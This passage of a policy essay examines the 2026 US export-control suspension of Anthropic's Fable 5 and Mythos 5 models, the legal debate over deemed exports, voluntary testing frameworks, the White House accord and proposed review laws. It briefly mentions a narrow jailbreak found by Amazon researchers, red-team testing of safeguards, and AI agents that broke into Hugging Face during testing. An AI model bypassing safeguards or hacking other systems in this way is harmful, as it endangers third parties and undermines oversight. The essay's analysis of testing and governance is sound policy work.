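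Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the government's speed, arguing that if officials feared a bypass would give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and debate the technical merits later. Because nobody can take back an exploit, that is a good reason to pause access for a few days, but a weaker one for a pause of nearly three weeks over abilities that other public models already had.

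The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter, which exempted the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Glasswing's foreign members had to wait, regardless of their record as defenders. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable returned on 1 July.

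### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

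Anthropic's own commitments are more detailed. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. It will promptly tell officials about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government tests and research.

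Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable even harder to use for defence. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the classifier hinders honest programmers while barely limiting what attackers can do.

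According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own specialists later rated highly. Strong safeguards can still have gaps, but that was also true of every other model on the market.

### Is using a model an export?

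Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

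Shipping a chip to Shanghai is clearly an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of a deemed export, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. The legal question is therefore whether Fable's answer to a French engineer at a Boston hospital counts as a release of technology.

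Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use the model is probably not an export, because the user sees an answer but never the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

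The department could reply that access to a model amounts to release because users can copy its abilities by distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from one to its source code. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some of Fable's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer.

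The order was also broader than one of the rules it cited. It covered foreigners from every country, while the rule concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide who was right.

R Street objects that such controls work only where a physical chokepoint exists. This objection applies much better to open-weight models than to a model that runs only on its developer's servers, which are a chokepoint, as the shutdown within hours showed.

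### The voluntary order of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and to consult officials about who those partners should be. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

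The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It directed other officials to form a clearinghouse with the industry to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. If five companies were about to scan the same X-ray library, for example, a working clearinghouse could spare the library's maintainers four duplicate reports.

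Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The clause applies only to that section, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from imposing a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law.

Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan. Although the government had not ordered the limit, its request would have been hard to refuse. The Commerce Department had just shut down a rival's newest models after that rival, according to Sacks, refused a request.

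This is one way a voluntary scheme can be binding in practice. When the order appeared, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as voluntary in form but backed by substantial new government machinery.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration had completed the framework for government access by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It decided to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

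Details of the Trump administration's AI framework come from unnamed sources. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open-weight models is a large gap, because nobody can withdraw them after release, so reviewing them beforehand is most valuable. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) adds that it was still unclear who would review the models, and that the framework sets no standard for reporting incidents publicly.

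Secrecy may also favour the companies taking part in the government's discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' warning that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. Some secrecy is reasonable, since published test questions would soon end up in training data. But the government could keep the questions classified and still publish who reviews a model, the deadline for the review, and how a developer can challenge the result.

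### What government testers can do

CAISI has voluntary agreements with the main American developers to test models before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), this work focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the new framework may build on it. Britain's AISI does similar work, and both institutes examine models' safeguards as well as their capabilities. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent a combined thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous help, but Amazon's researchers found a narrow one.

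Neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a release. CAISI's testers could warn a developer or tell officials with stronger powers, such as the commerce secretary. AISI can advise ministers and publish its findings. Both depend on developers agreeing to hand over their models.

Thirty days should be long enough for much of the testing, because Astra needed only 41 hours to complete its browser exploit and testers can run several attempts at once. The greater weakness is that reviewers in a voluntary review don't have to reach a verdict, and the developer doesn't have to follow one if they do.

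Government advice has also begun to cover the period before release. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that it is contained before AI agents resume work, and notify the government. OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out similar steps for themselves after July.

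### Laws and promises

Existing laws mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks rather than seek permission. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to regulators. The risks they must consider include those from development. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so regulators have much more power over released models than unreleased ones.

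California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must report critical safety incidents too, but the law defines these mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and Axios concluded in September that state laws did not cover that kind of incident. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

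These state laws may not last in their present form. In June, Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is a promise and not a law. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control:

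- internal controls that track models during training and deployment and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

As written, the accord covers internal testing better than most of the laws do. But it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord fits on a single page.

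On 3 December, officials and the companies added dates to the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but will learn little about its controls unless the company publishes the auditor's findings.

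| Instrument | Legally binding? | Effect on internal testing | Effect on trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Yes, until 30 June | Barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models | Listed who could use Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Limited before a model goes on the market | Does not say whom to admit |
| California's law | Yes | Requires summaries of risks from internal use | Does not say whom to admit |
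| Executive order | Not on developers | Developers may seek a ruling on a model still under development | Officials may help choose partners |
| White House accord | No | Controls and audits during training | None stated |

A company that breaks its promises under the accord might still face the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a signatory advertised an audit that never happened, the FTC could plausibly treat the claim as deception. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. Crowell & Moring expected the task force to report within 120 days of its creation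 on 4 October, or by early February 2027.

### Company control, government control and a mixture

| | Company decides | Government decides | Government can block, under published rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its own model best | Has classified intelligence but fewer people who know the model | Can draw on both, and on outside testers |
| Speed | Can change a safeguard in hours | Shut Fable in hours, but took 18 days to lift the order | Slower, unless it includes an emergency power |
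| Accountability | To its board, customers and owners | To courts and Congress, if they can see the reasons | To courts, against a written standard |
| Conflict of interest | Earns money from release | May want the model for its own operations, or favour some firms | Both conflicts remain, but each side can check the other |

Trump is the most prominent supporter of company control, which he calls "tremendous self-policing". Ferguson has warned that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. This is a fair worry, because a two-month government review would be much harder on a small developer than on OpenAI. But under self-policing, the company that profits from releasing a model also decides whether to release it.

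Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the government to review powerful models before anyone deploys them. He argues that outside testing firms can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. A developer would have to give the NSA its model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

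If that law had applied to Astra, and the review had started when OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September, the general release could have slipped from 3 September to the end of October. Ordinary users would have waited two months, and the defenders in Daybreak might have too if the regulations counted trusted access as deployment. The bill would have done little to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

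The choice of the NSA as reviewer is the bill's most doubtful feature. The agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks because it carries them out, and it was reportedly exploring offensive uses of Mythos. It might see a flaw-finding model as an asset to keep from others, or use the review period to search for software flaws to exploit. The executive order calls for limits on how the government may use models it receives early, but the public can't see what limits the framework sets. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the rival FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports.

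Days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. His essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, also called for protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the letter arrived, Anthropic repeated that the government should have this power, but only under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

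Anthropic had an interest in criticising the order, but its criticism has merit. The letter gave no specific reasons, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable skills. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the decision. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but without written reasons and a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was a punishment or a security measure.

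Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. A clear American law would only partly reassure them, because a foreign hospital could still lose access through a decision its own government had no say in.

Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. The June case supports him because the government has already shown it can stop a hosted model within hours. A statute would therefore mainly add limits and predictability to a power officials have used. It could, for example, let officials suspend a model for a few days in an emergency, then require them to give their reasons to the developer and a court.

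Such a law would need a way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, so Anthropic has proposed a standard that favours its own side of the June dispute. The criteria are still good, and a government tester could apply them independently and publish the score.
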